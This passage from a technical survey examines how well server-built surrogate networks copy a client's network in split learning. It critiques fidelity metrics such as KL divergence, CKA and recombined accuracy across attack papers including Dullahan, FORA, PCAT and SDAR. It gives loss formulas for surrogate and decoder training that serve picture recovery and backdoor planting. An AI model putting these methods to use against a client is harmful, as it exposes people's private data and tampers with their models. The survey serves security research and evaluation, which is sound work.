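KL divergence also depends on which embedding comes first. Swapping the embeddings lowers the softmax value for the second pair from 0.160 to 0.116. For the first pair, dividing by the total now gives infinity instead of 0.313, because (2, 1, 0) gives no probability to the third coordinate and (5, 4, 3) gives it a quarter. This would happen often with ReLU embeddings, which usually contain many zeros. Replacing zeros with a small constant avoids the infinity, but the result then depends on the constant. Here it is about 2.9 nats with 10⁻⁶ and 6.4 nats with 10⁻¹².

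Softmax never gives an exact zero, but it requires a choice of temperature. Dividing the coordinates by 4 before the softmax, as in the distillation example, reduces the second pair's KL from 0.160 to 0.020 without changing either network. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) gives an approximation that helps explain this. When the scores change slightly, the KL is about half the variance of the changes, weighted by the original probabilities. At high temperatures, the KL is therefore roughly proportional to the inverse square of the temperature.

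If all 16,384 coordinates are small, softmax gives them nearly equal weight. By the same approximation, a surrogate that is typically off by 0.1 on each has a KL of only about 0.005 nats, although the straight-line distance between the embeddings is 12.8. If a few coordinates are large, softmax gives them most of the weight, and errors in the others have little effect on the KL. For example, the KL between (10, 0, 0) and (10, 2, 0) is about 0.0002 nats, even though the surrogate has switched on a feature that was off in the client's embedding.

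Even the averaging can change the result. Pu and colleagues used PyTorch, whose KL function has long divided by default by the number of coordinates as well as the number of pictures. With this default, the reported divergence would be 16,384 times too small. The before and after values can reasonably be compared with each other if the settings were the same, but not with values from another paper.

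### An untrained network is easy to beat

A large fall in KL doesn't necessarily mean that the surrogate has learned to distinguish pictures as the client does. Suppose the client outputs (4, 1, 0) for one picture and (4, 0, 1) for another, while an untrained surrogate outputs (0, 0, 0) for both. After softmax, the average KL is 0.82 nats. If the surrogate, after training, outputs (4, 0, 1) for the first picture and (4, 1, 0) for the second, it has swapped the two pictures, but the KL still falls by 96 percent, to 0.029 nats. A surrogate that output (4, 0.5, 0.5) for every picture would have an even lower KL, 0.007 nats.

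Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, recommend a control that would expose this. They keep one network's outputs in order, repeatedly shuffle the other's among the inputs, and recalculate the similarity each time to see how high it gets by chance. In the example, swapping the surrogate's two outputs reduces the KL from 0.029 to zero.

The surrogate in *Dullahan* must have done better than a network that ignored or scrambled its pictures, because such a network would be unlikely to reach 55 percent accuracy with ten classes. The accuracy is therefore better evidence that the surrogate copied the client network than the fall in KL divergence is.

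### Comparing whole collections of embeddings

Another approach is to leave the embeddings as they are and compare their distributions over many pictures. The client's embeddings of the test set form one sample and the surrogate's form another. This doesn't test whether the networks agree on any particular picture, and the sign-flipped surrogate from the previous section would get a perfect score. Pu and colleagues describe comparing outputs "for the same input sample", so they probably didn't do this. But other researchers who report a KL between embeddings could mean either comparison.

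A histogram, the simplest way to estimate a distribution, is impractical for 16,384 coordinates because ten bins per coordinate would require 10¹⁶³⁸⁴ bins, nearly all of them empty. Separate histograms for each coordinate are practical but ignore how the coordinates vary together. A single histogram of all the numbers in an embedding also ignores their positions, so (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) would have identical histograms.

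Fitting a normal distribution to each sample replaces the bins with a formula. If the client's embeddings have mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁, and the surrogate's have μ₂ and Σ₂, the divergence in d dimensions is

D = ½ [tr(Σ₂⁻¹Σ₁) + (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ Σ₂⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁) − d + ln(det Σ₂ / det Σ₁)],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and det is its determinant. In one dimension, if the means are equal and the surrogate's standard deviation is twice the client's, the KL is 0.318 nats with the client first and 0.807 with the surrogate first.

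For 16,384 coordinates, each covariance matrix has about 134 million distinct entries. CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are too few to estimate them, and the resulting matrix has no inverse, so the formula needs some adjustment. A researcher could ignore the covariances between coordinates, but then tiny differences add up, and a KL of 0.001 nats per coordinate gives a total of 16.4 nats. ReLU outputs are also far from normally distributed because many are exactly zero.

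Nearest-neighbor estimates need neither bins nor an assumed shape. For each of n client embeddings, let ρᵢ be the distance to the nearest other client embedding, and νᵢ the distance to the nearest of m surrogate embeddings. A standard estimate is

D ≈ (d/n) Σᵢ ln(νᵢ/ρᵢ) + ln(m/(n − 1)).

The estimate is large if the client's embeddings lie closer to one another than to the surrogate's. The factor d makes it sensitive to small changes in these distances when the embeddings have many dimensions. With 16,384 coordinates, increasing every νᵢ by 1 percent adds 163 nats.

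Better estimators wouldn't solve the underlying problem, which is that the true KL divergence may be infinite. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so each network's embeddings lie on a surface with at most 3,072 dimensions in a 16,384-dimensional space. The surfaces of two different networks may hardly overlap, just as two curves drawn on a page usually meet at only a few points. If so, the divergence between the two populations of embeddings is infinite however close together the surfaces are, and any finite estimate mostly reflects how the method smooths the data.

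### What a small divergence guarantees

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL value into a limit on how much probabilities can differ. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2).

*Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a study of compressed language models, prefers total variation as a fidelity measure because it is easy to interpret. Total variation is the fraction of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

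In the three-class example from the first section, the KL was 0.085 nats, so the total variation is at most 0.206, and its actual value is 0.2. A KL of 0.02 nats limits total variation to 0.1. At 2 nats or more, the inequality places no further limit on total variation, which can never exceed 1.

This inequality is useful for the final class probabilities of a single picture. If the KL is 0.02 nats, no class's probability can change by more than 0.1, so the top class can change only if the original model's lead over another class was 0.2 or less. For embeddings after softmax, the inequality limits only how much the softmax probabilities differ, and f_s never receives those probabilities.

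A small KL between populations of raw embeddings does have consequences for the predictions, assuming someone could measure it. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same function h to two random quantities cannot increase the KL divergence between their distributions:

D(h(Z)‖h(Z̃)) ≤ D(Z‖Z̃).

Suppose the KL divergence between the distributions of the client's and the surrogate's embeddings of a random picture is 0.02 nats. Both embeddings pass through the same remaining layers and the same choice of the top class, so the KL divergence between the frequencies of the predicted classes is also at most 0.02 nats, and their total variation distance is at most 0.1. If the original model labels 30 percent of pictures as cats, the recombined model must label between 20 and 40 percent as cats.

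A surrogate can match the client's population of embeddings without giving each picture the same embedding as the client does. Suppose half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and the original model classifies them all correctly. A surrogate that swaps the embeddings of cats and dogs can reproduce the client's population exactly. The KL divergence is then zero, but the recombined model misclassifies every picture.

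To say something about accuracy, the comparison has to include the correct label Y. Whether a prediction is right depends only on the embedding and the label. If the KL between the pairs (Z, Y) and (Z̃, Y) is 0.02 nats, the two accuracies can differ by at most ten percentage points. Both networks see the same pictures with the same labels, so this KL is simply an average over the classes:

D = Σ_y P(y) D(Z given y ‖ Z̃ given y).

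The surrogate that confuses cats with dogs fails this test. But one that swaps the embeddings of different cats can still pass, so even this version does not guarantee that the models agree on individual pictures.

### From KL to changed decisions

Pinsker's inequality gives a worst case. For a more typical one, Felicio measured how KL relates to changed decisions in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. At each position in a text, the original and the copy predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) from the same preceding words. Felicio put the original first in the KL because the aim was to find out how the original's decisions changed.

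The share of positions where the top choice changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Predicting that share from KL required taking the square root and applying a conversion factor that varied fourfold across models and texts, so comparing KL values between papers is risky. Felicio compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose shares of changed top choices differed by at least 10 percent. KL was lower for the copy with more changes in 11 percent of pairs, and total variation was lower for that copy in 1 percent.

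The square root arises because a small change of size ε in the scores moves the gap between the top two choices in proportion to ε, while the KL grows with ε². As a result, the same average KL can correspond to different average limits on total variation. If ten pictures each have a KL of 0.08 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to 0.2 on each. If one has a KL of 0.8 and the other nine match perfectly, the average KL is still 0.08, but the average limit is only 0.063.

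Surrogates of client networks are probably much rougher copies than most of these compressed models. The square-root relation held for KL divergences up to about 0.25 nats and broke down completely under the most severe compression, where at least 94 percent of decisions changed. The ratio of 1.05 should be checked before it is applied to a surrogate. Total variation is easy to calculate from the same probabilities as KL, so it makes sense to report both.

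Changed decisions also aren't always worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, compared KL with benchmark scores for 28 compressed versions of one language model and 41 of another. Across all versions of each model, higher KL went with lower scores (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant.

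Nikolić and colleagues explain this by separating the number of disagreements from their direction. If a copy and its original differ in correctness on v of N questions, and the copy is the correct one in a fraction f of those cases, then

copy's score = original's score + v(2f − 1)/N.

KL mostly tracked v. If the copy disagrees with the original on 20 of 100 questions, it scores 20 points lower when every change is for the worse, but the same when half are improvements and half are for the worse. A surrogate's changes are less likely to be improvements, because f_s learned to work with the client's embeddings and most departures from them should reduce accuracy. Still, a small difference in KL between two good surrogates may not show which one gives the more accurate recombined model.

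### Close predictions from different representations

If the researcher compares only final class probabilities, the layers after the cut can hide differences between the embeddings. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They study models that score each class by taking the dot product of a vector for that class and the model's last internal representation of the picture. The KL divergence between two such models' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation turns one model's representations into the other's.

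Their construction arranges the classes in a different order in each model's representation space. Making the class vectors longer makes both models more confident in the same top class, so their disagreements about unlikely classes affect the KL less and less. In a numerical example, the KL fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001 nats, while a correlation measure that equals 1 for linearly related representations never rose above 0.001.

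Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two networks trained on CIFAR-10. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network's representation space, and between automobiles and horses in the other's. The networks performed similarly, but the KL between them was about 1.1 nats, so they don't show that representations can differ this way when the KL is small.

A later paper examines how much a small KL can guarantee if no probability is too close to zero. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare two sets of scores, u and v, after subtracting each set's average. The KL is never more than half their squared distance. In the other direction, if every probability is at least p_min, which must be below 1/3, then

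‖u − v‖² ≤ [4 (ln p_min)² / p_min] × KL.

This bound is very loose when the embeddings have many coordinates. For an embedding of 16,384 numbers whose smallest softmax probability is one in a million, a KL divergence of 0.001 nats guarantees only that the mean squared difference between the centered embeddings is below about 47. The bound also does not limit the difference between the embeddings' averages, because softmax removes it.

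The paper's distillation experiments suggest that this matters in practice. One teacher network identified bird species with 91 percent accuracy, and a linear classifier predicted other attributes, such as crest color, from its representations with 92 percent accuracy. Students trained to minimize the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions identified species with 93 percent accuracy, but attribute accuracy from their representations was only 6 percent, compared with about 3 percent for guessing. Students trained to match the teacher's scores directly reached 92 percent on species and 72 to 75 percent on attributes.

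However, the students trained on scores also ended up with a lower KL than those trained on KL, so the experiment doesn't compare students with equally close predictions. Some of the gap may come from how well each loss trains the students. The theory also covers only the last representation before softmax, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending it to earlier layers as an open problem. A surrogate in a split network has less freedom in one respect, because it must work with a fixed f_s and can't rearrange the class vectors. Still, the results are a good reason to examine the embeddings as well as the predictions.

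### Measures that need no probabilities

Embeddings can be compared without turning them into distributions at all. The alternatives to KL differ mainly in what they ignore.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | embeddings of the same picture | whether f_s uses the coordinates that differ |
| Cosine similarity | embeddings of the same picture | a change of scale |
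| Centered kernel alignment | relations between pictures | rotation, reflection, reordered coordinates, a change of overall scale |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | two populations of embeddings | which picture produced which embedding |
| Prediction agreement | top classes for the same picture | changes in confidence, and anything f_s discards |

Mean squared error suits a surrogate that has to replace f_c, because the output of f_s depends on the value at each position of the embedding it receives. Dividing this error by the variance of the client's embeddings puts it on the same scale as the sign-flip example, where a surrogate that ignored its input scored 1.

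Cosine similarity can be misleadingly high for unrelated ReLU embeddings, since none of their coordinates are negative. For example, if a random half of each embedding's coordinates are 1 and the rest are 0, two unrelated embeddings have a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is popular in research on whether different networks learn similar representations. It first calculates how similar each network makes every pair of pictures, then compares the two tables of similarities. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two tables after centering. In its linear form,

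CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y have one row per picture and each column has a mean of zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If Y = −X, the score is 1. CKA thus gives full marks to the sign-flipped surrogate, and also to one whose coordinates are in the wrong order. Neither could be relied on to work with f_s. This is a sensible property for comparing networks that have never met, but not for judging a replacement part.

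CKA can also be high by chance. Gröger and colleagues show that the score for unrelated representations grows with the number of coordinates relative to the number of inputs. For d independent coordinates with equal variance and n pictures, the chance score is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.62 for 16,384 coordinates and 10,000 pictures. Real coordinates are correlated, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that the chance score depends on their effective dimension, so the score should be lower in practice. Shuffling the pictures gives the right baseline for a particular pair of networks.

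In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no unbiased estimate of CKA exists. They propose using the distance between the two tables instead of the angle. The square of this distance has an unbiased estimate, and the error shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the input dimension. This would help with small test sets, but the distance still ignores rotations and sign flips.

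Prediction agreement is the usual measure of fidelity in research on model theft. *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (2025) uses it together with KL divergence. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, recommends that papers claiming to have recovered the original function also test on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) does this, using 4,000 random inputs and 10,000 test pictures. Random inputs matter much less for a surrogate that will only process natural pictures.

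Perfect agreement may also be impossible. The networks studied in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* can produce different outputs when run twice on the same picture, so the paper estimates the highest agreement any copy could reach. Measuring agreement with a client that adds random noise to its embeddings would require a similar correction.

### What a paper should report

No single number covers both the embeddings and the predictions. A paper that trains a surrogate should report at least the following, on test pictures that neither network saw in training:

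1. The mean squared error between the two networks' embeddings of the same pictures, divided by the variance of the client's embeddings.
2. Recombined accuracy, next to the original model's accuracy and the share of pictures on which the two models choose the same class.
3. The average KL divergence and total variation between the final class probabilities, with the original model first. If the paper also gives a KL between embeddings, it should state the conversion, temperature, direction and method of averaging.
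4. The same measures for an untrained surrogate, for one that always returns the client's average embedding, and for the trained surrogate with its outputs shuffled among the pictures.
5. The results of several training runs from different random starts.

The repeated runs are worth the extra computing time because one good score may not be typical of the method. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) found that stolen models with high fidelity could still differ substantially from one another. Surrogates of a client network could differ in the same way, especially if some runs converge to an inverted copy.

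To get a rough upper limit on the surrogate's performance, the researcher can also train a network with the same architecture on the client's true picture–embedding pairs. If that network does well and the surrogate does badly, the architecture is adequate and the surrogate is limited by what the server can learn without those pairs. If both do badly, the surrogate may only be too small.

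## How far the copies fall short, and when that matters

Recombined accuracy is a more direct test than KL divergence of whether a surrogate could replace the client network. In *A Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Without-Label-Sharing Split Learning*, a version of *Dullahan* under another title, Pu, Ding and colleagues (2024) report that training their surrogate raised this accuracy from 10.12 to 55.48 percent, compared with 81.30 percent for the original model. They don't name the dataset for this test, but they give the same 81.30 percent elsewhere for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

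### What 55 percent is worth

Replacing the client network with the surrogate lowers accuracy by 25.8 points. In a standard ResNet-50, the client's ten layers contain only about 1 percent of the parameters. The server already has nearly all the rest, trained on all of the client's data, but the recombined model makes 2.4 times as many mistakes as the original.

The result looks better as a share of the possible improvement over the untrained surrogate:

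(55.48 − 10.12) / (81.30 − 10.12) = 45.36 / 71.18 ≈ 0.64.

By this measure, training recovered about 64 percent of the lost accuracy. But a model can get 10 percent on CIFAR-10 by giving every picture the same label, and almost any information about the pictures improves on that. If a surrogate only let the server network tell animals from vehicles, guessing within each group would give 20 percent accuracy, which is 14 percent of the possible improvement. A network can learn to make that distinction without copying the client network.

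A complete network trained on the auxiliary data alone would be a better baseline, but Pu and colleagues don't report one. Their server has 5,000 pictures, 500 of each class. It must know at least some of the labels, because a later step of the attack picks out the pictures of one chosen class. If it can label them all, it can train a classifier without using the client's embeddings. With that classifier's accuracy, a, as the starting point, the share recovered becomes

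(55.48 − a) / (81.30 − a).

This is 29 percent if a is 45, and negative if a is above 55.48.

A negative share is quite likely. In Gao and Zhang's experiments, a VGG16 trained on only 250 CIFAR-10 pictures per class scored 74.16 percent. Their training setup was probably better, since their original model scored 93.2 percent, 11.9 points more than the ResNet-50 here. Subtracting those 11.9 points still leaves about 62 percent. This is a crude comparison between different networks, but it suggests that the server could have had a better classifier without using the client.

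The surrogate could still be a useful copy, because a classifier trained from scratch would not reproduce the client's embeddings. The accuracies are a poor measure of how good a copy it is, since with those accuracies the recombined model could agree with the original on anywhere from 37 to 74 percent of the test pictures.

There is even less evidence when the server doesn't know the client's architecture. Pu and colleagues report only how well the backdoor worked in that case, not the surrogates' KL divergence or recombined accuracy. Yet they explain several results by how similar the surrogate is to the client. They attribute a slightly lower success rate on ResNet-50 to a larger difference between the two networks, and steadier results on VGG16 to a smaller difference, because VGG16 has a simpler structure.

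Both explanations are plausible, but similarity was measured only for ResNet-50 with a known architecture. If an unknown architecture makes the surrogate worse and a worse surrogate lowers the success rate, the rate should also have fallen on VGG16, but it rose slightly. The two sets of tests also aren't fully comparable, because the server used about twice as many passes to plant the backdoor when the architecture was unknown. The extra passes could have hidden the effect of a worse surrogate.

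### Comparing three surrogates by their embeddings

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* has the most useful direct comparison of surrogates because it measures three methods against the same client networks. The table shows how similar each surrogate's embeddings are to the client's at the second split point, for MobileNet on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CelebA.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, cosine similarity | CIFAR-10, mean squared error | CelebA, cosine similarity | CelebA, mean squared error |
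|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | 0.200 | 1.041 | 0.333 | 50.773 |
| PCAT | 0.592 | 0.528 | 0.480 | 1.353 |
| FORA | 0.810 | 0.274 | 0.778 | 0.753 |

FORA is the closest on both measures and both datasets. But a cosine similarity of 0.810 is less impressive than it may sound. If z is the client's embedding and ẑ is the surrogate's, the smallest relative error that any rescaling of ẑ can achieve is

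min over a of ‖z − aẑ‖² / ‖z‖² = 1 − cos²(z, ẑ).

For a picture with a cosine similarity of 0.810, about a third (0.34) of the embedding's squared length is missing even at the best scale. The missing share is 0.65 at PCAT's average cosine similarity on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 at UnSplit's. On CelebA, the corresponding shares are 0.39 for FORA, 0.77 for PCAT and 0.89 for UnSplit.

UnSplit's squared error on CelebA is far too large to come only from its embeddings pointing in the wrong direction. If we treat the averages as describing one typical picture, PCAT's results imply that the client's values have a mean square of at most about 1.8. UnSplit's error could then reach 50.8 only if its surrogate produced values more than five times as large as the client's. This would fit the ambiguity of scale described earlier, in which larger weights make up for a faded picture.

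The paper doesn't report scores for an untrained surrogate, or for the trained surrogates with their outputs shuffled among the pictures. These controls matter most for PCAT, because unrelated embeddings can have a cosine similarity of around 0.5 when none of their values are negative. PCAT's scores of 0.592 and 0.480 may therefore reflect less copying than they seem to.

According to *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, PCAT produces embeddings that suit the server network but fails to imitate the client. The table supports the claim that PCAT fails to imitate the client. The paper gives no recombined accuracy for any of the three surrogates, so it doesn't show whether PCAT's embeddings suit the server network.

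### Networks that fit together without agreeing

Research on model stitching suggests that this combination is possible. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched together pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random initializations.

When the parts were joined without any adjustment, the stitched network's predictions on CIFAR-10 differed greatly from those of the network that supplied the last part. The average cross-entropy between the two was 6.99 for a ten-layer network and 4.69 for ResNet-20. Both are much worse than the ln 10, or about 2.30, that a model would score by giving every class a probability of 10 percent.

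A single trainable layer at the joint fixed most of this. ResNet-20 came close to its original accuracy at most joints and kept 80 percent of it at the worst one, just after the first convolution. Two networks trained separately on the same task thus seem to learn features that are largely interchangeable after a simple conversion. A surrogate can learn this conversion as part of its own last layer, which may be one reason PCAT worked with so few labeled pictures.

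Balogh and Jelasity's detectors showed, however, that the converted features don't have to match the original ones. The pair also used stitched accuracy to find which layer of a network was most similar to a given layer of the same network, which should always be the layer itself. When they trained the joint on labels, they got this result for only 64 percent of the layers tested in ResNet-18 and 24 percent in a small vision transformer. When they trained the joint to reproduce the receiving network's features, they got it every time.

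Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, went further and successfully stitched networks trained for different tasks, on different types of data, into image classifiers. Even random noise arranged in clusters worked. Presumably the joint only had to map each cluster to features that the receiving network assigned to one class. A surrogate's task is harder because it has to classify a picture, but it doesn't need the client's features to do that either.

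Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, give an example closer to a surrogate. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 pictures with an added pixel whose color indicated the class. That network scored only slightly above chance on ordinary CIFAR-10, so it had learned to use the pixel and little else. Yet when they connected its deeper layers to the end of a normally trained network and tested the combined network on pictures with the pixel, its predictions agreed closely with the normal network's.

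Athanasiadis and colleagues then changed how they trained the joint. For each training picture, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the front network gave it almost the same features as the picture. The receiving network may still process the two inputs quite differently. They trained the joint on these new inputs to reproduce what the receiving network does with them, then tested it on normal pictures. Agreement for the pixel-trained network quickly fell to chance in the deeper layers, while networks that differed only in their random start remained much more similar. But when they trained the joint on class labels instead, the new inputs did not reveal the difference. They acknowledge that there is no definitive measure of similarity to check theirs against.

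A server that judges its surrogate on auxiliary pictures could run into the same problem. If those pictures reveal the class through a clue missing from the client's pictures, such as a background that always appears with one product, the surrogate may score well by using that clue. The score would then overstate both how well the surrogate works on the client's pictures and how much of the client's network it has copied.

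A surrogate can also have embeddings close to the client's and still have poor accuracy. When Csiszárik and colleagues fitted the joint by minimizing the distance between features, without using the task, the results were often good, but accuracy collapsed at several layers. A small error can do harm if the later layers are sensitive to its direction. It can also grow as it passes through them. If each of ten layers magnified an error by 20 percent, it would be about six times as large at the end.

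Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, saw errors grow in this way when they connected DINOv2 and SigLIP2, two large general-purpose image networks with 24 layers each. Their joint matched the receiving network's features very closely where the two networks connected, but the final features were much further apart, especially when the joint was near the beginning. This gap affected accuracy less than its size suggests. For a joint after layer 2, training to match the final features, rather than those at the connection, raised accuracy on a difficult image classification task only from 49.4 to 51.4 percent.

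Training that early joint on labels worked much worse, giving 25.1 percent. Mai and colleagues think this is because the training signal passes back through so many fixed layers to reach the joint. PCAT also sends its signal back through the server network, but it did best at shallow splits. It trained a whole front end on much smaller networks, so the difficulty may not apply to it. The remedy wouldn't help a split-learning server, because it requires the original network's final features for the same picture, and the server can't compute those without f_c.

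How to interpret recombined accuracy therefore depends on how the surrogate was trained. Balogh and Jelasity consider high accuracy from stitching trained on labels to be unreliable evidence that two representations are similar, but they still accept low accuracy as evidence that the representations differ. If training aimed directly at accuracy can't achieve it, the two parts are probably incompatible. This reasoning doesn't apply to Pu and colleagues' surrogate, which was not trained on labels or through the server network. Its 55 percent accuracy could come from embeddings that are badly wrong or from fairly good ones whose errors happen to reduce accuracy a lot. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), the design and position of the joint and random variation in training it can also change the conclusion.

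### Where the missing accuracy may have gone

In *Dullahan*, the surrogate had the client's architecture and the auxiliary pictures came from the same source as the client's, so two common explanations for a poor copy can't account for the missing 26 points. The remaining possible explanations are the small number of auxiliary pictures, the training objective, the random initialization and the difficulty of training against a discriminator.

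Networks trained with the same settings can still differ clearly because of their random starts. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* trained three networks to recognize smiles, changing only the random start, and mapped which parts of a face most influenced the output. The maps clearly differed. In an experiment with Nielsen and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks, which also differed only in their random start, the test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), but the average correlation between their representations was only 0.55, even after the best linear conversion.

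Wider networks seem to have less of this problem. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks of each width on artificial data and found that the wider ones learned more similar representations, with less variation between runs. Csiszárik and colleagues found that wider versions of ResNet-20 were easier to stitch. If surrogates behave the same way, results for a wide client may be too optimistic for a narrow one. Zhu and colleagues argued the same about PCAT, for a different reason.

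A different starting point need not leave a lasting gap, though. If the server knew the client's embedding of each auxiliary picture, it could train the surrogate toward that embedding from any reasonable starting point. The starting point matters more when several surrogates satisfy the training objective equally well, because it can then determine which one the server ends up with.

The training objective is ambiguous because it matches only the two collections of embeddings. This is a plausible cause of the gap, but Pu and colleagues give only one recombined accuracy for a trained surrogate. If repeated runs gave scores scattered between, say, 20 and 75 percent, that would suggest the surrogates had reached different solutions, while scores all near 55 percent would suggest a shared cause.

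Training the same surrogate on the client's true embeddings of the same 5,000 pictures would help show how much of the shortfall comes from the objective and how much from the shortage of pictures. If recombined accuracy rose close to 81 percent, 5,000 pictures would be enough and the missing pairs would be the main problem. If it stayed near 55 percent, matching the two collections better would be unlikely to help much.

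**Depth.** It is hard to tell how much of a surrogate's error comes from a deeper split. FORA's recovered pictures get worse with depth, but this would happen even with a perfect copy, because deeper embeddings contain less information about the picture. He and colleagues controlled for this by also running their search with the real client network. Pu and colleagues found that the backdoor worked about equally well with clients of 4, 7 and 10 ResNet-50 layers, but they didn't report the surrogates' accuracy at each depth.

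A deeper split can also lower recombined accuracy, because the surrogate has more layers to imitate, or raise it, because fewer layers follow the surrogate to magnify its errors.

Differences between the server's pictures and the client's may do more damage to a decoder than to the surrogate. FORA's surrogate had similar cosine similarities on CIFAR-10 (0.810) and CelebA (0.778), but the structural similarity of the recovered pictures fell from 0.830 to 0.476. This much larger drop suggests that the decoder, trained on faces from a different collection, had trouble with the client's faces even when the embeddings matched fairly well. But the two tests also used different networks and picture sizes. The paper doesn't give the surrogate's cosine similarity when the server had faces from CelebA itself, which would have settled the question.

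The FORA and PCAT results suggest that a mismatch between the surrogate's architecture and the client's is a smaller problem at shallow splits. They provide little evidence about fidelity at deep splits, where a generic surrogate would have more of the network to reproduce.

### How good a copy has to be

Pu and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate still differs from the client network, but call it "enough" for their purpose. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded in 75.4 percent of cases, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs fell only from 81.30 to 80.18 percent. The surrogate's mistakes hardly affect ordinary users, because the client keeps using its real network and the server needs the surrogate only to prepare the attack.

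The result shows that a copy this poor can be enough, but not how much its quality contributed. The paper doesn't report a success rate for an untrained surrogate. ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 also had the lowest success rate of the nine combinations of model and dataset, while VGG16 on MNIST had the highest, at 100 percent. Better surrogates might explain the higher rates, but so might easier datasets or differences between the models, and Pu and colleagues give a recombined accuracy only for ResNet-50. It is also unclear how much surrogate quality contributed to Fan and colleagues' results with misleading inputs.

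Recovering the client's pictures requires a surrogate whose embeddings match the client's, but perhaps not very closely. At the second CIFAR-10 split in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, PCAT's embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.592 to the client's, yet its recovered pictures scored 0.642, well above He and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 for recognizable pictures. Even a rough picture can reveal a diagnosis or a person's identity. High recombined accuracy does not guarantee that the embeddings match well enough to recover pictures, as the simple surrogate of Zhu and colleagues showed.

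A provider who wants to run the service without the client needs a much more accurate copy. With the *Dullahan* surrogate, 100,000 predictions would include about 44,500 mistakes instead of 18,700, a difference customers would notice. Each additional percentage point of accuracy would remove 1,000 mistakes. The provider would also need to replace the last network, because the surrogate's 55.48 percent accuracy was measured with the client's real last network in place.

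PCAT's surrogates are far more suitable for this purpose, since they came within about four percentage points of the original model's accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the provider should compare the recombined model with the best model it could train on its own pictures, which it could sell without copying anything. In PCAT's main CIFAR-10 test, the recombined model was about 15 points more accurate than that alternative. If the *Dullahan* server could use its 5,000 pictures to train a classifier that was more than 55.48 percent accurate, its surrogate would have no value as a replacement for the client, however useful it was for the backdoor.

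## 2025 and 2026: passive simulators, tapped edge–cloud links and language models

Zhu and colleagues released SDAR (simulator decoding with adversarial regularization) in 2023 and presented it at the NDSS security symposium in 2025. It trains the surrogate, which they call a simulator, both to get the right labels through f_s and to match the client's collection of embeddings. A surrogate trained only for the labels can produce embeddings unlike the client's, while one trained only to match the collection can assign embeddings to the wrong pictures. The server follows the protocol throughout and trains the surrogate during split training.

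### Two losses for one surrogate

As in PCAT, the server trains the surrogate g through the current f_s, using its own labeled pictures x′. At each step, it updates g to reduce

L_g = CrossEntropy(f_s(g(x′)), y′) − λ₁ ln D(g(x′)).

The first term is PCAT's loss. The second comes from a discriminator D, which the server trains at the same time to reduce

L_D = −ln D(f_c(x)) − ln(1 − D(g(x′))).

In the two-part arrangement, D also receives the labels, so it compares embeddings within a class, for example the client's embeddings of cat images with the server's. Zhu and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.02 so that the second term would not dominate the first. When D cannot distinguish the two sets of embeddings, it returns 0.5 and the second term is 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014. Even a term this small can matter, because some differences between embeddings do not affect the output of f_s, and the first term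 does not correct those.

An example shows what each term can detect. Suppose every input is a pair of independent standard normal numbers (a, b), and the client network outputs them unchanged. The label records whether a is positive, and f_s depends only on a.

| Surrogate's output | Labels through f_s | Distribution of embeddings | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, 0) | right | wrong | 1 |
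| (−a, b) | wrong | right | 4 |
| (a, −b) | right | right | 4 |

The first surrogate would satisfy a loss based only on labels, and the second would satisfy one based only on matching distributions. SDAR's loss rules out both, but the third surrogate still satisfies it. Giving D the labels doesn't help, because b is unrelated to the label.

A surrogate that mirrored every picture from left to right would be a similar case, because a mirrored picture of a cat still looks like a natural picture of a cat, but convolutional layers can't mirror a whole picture. They can invert light and dark, but f_s learned from ordinary pictures and would probably misclassify many of the resulting negatives. SDAR should therefore be less prone to the inversion that may have spoiled FORA's results in the *LightSplit* tests.

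The server also trains a decoder r to turn embeddings back into pictures. Its loss has the same structure:

L_r = MSE(x′, r(g(x′))) − λ₂ ln D₂(r(f_c(x))).

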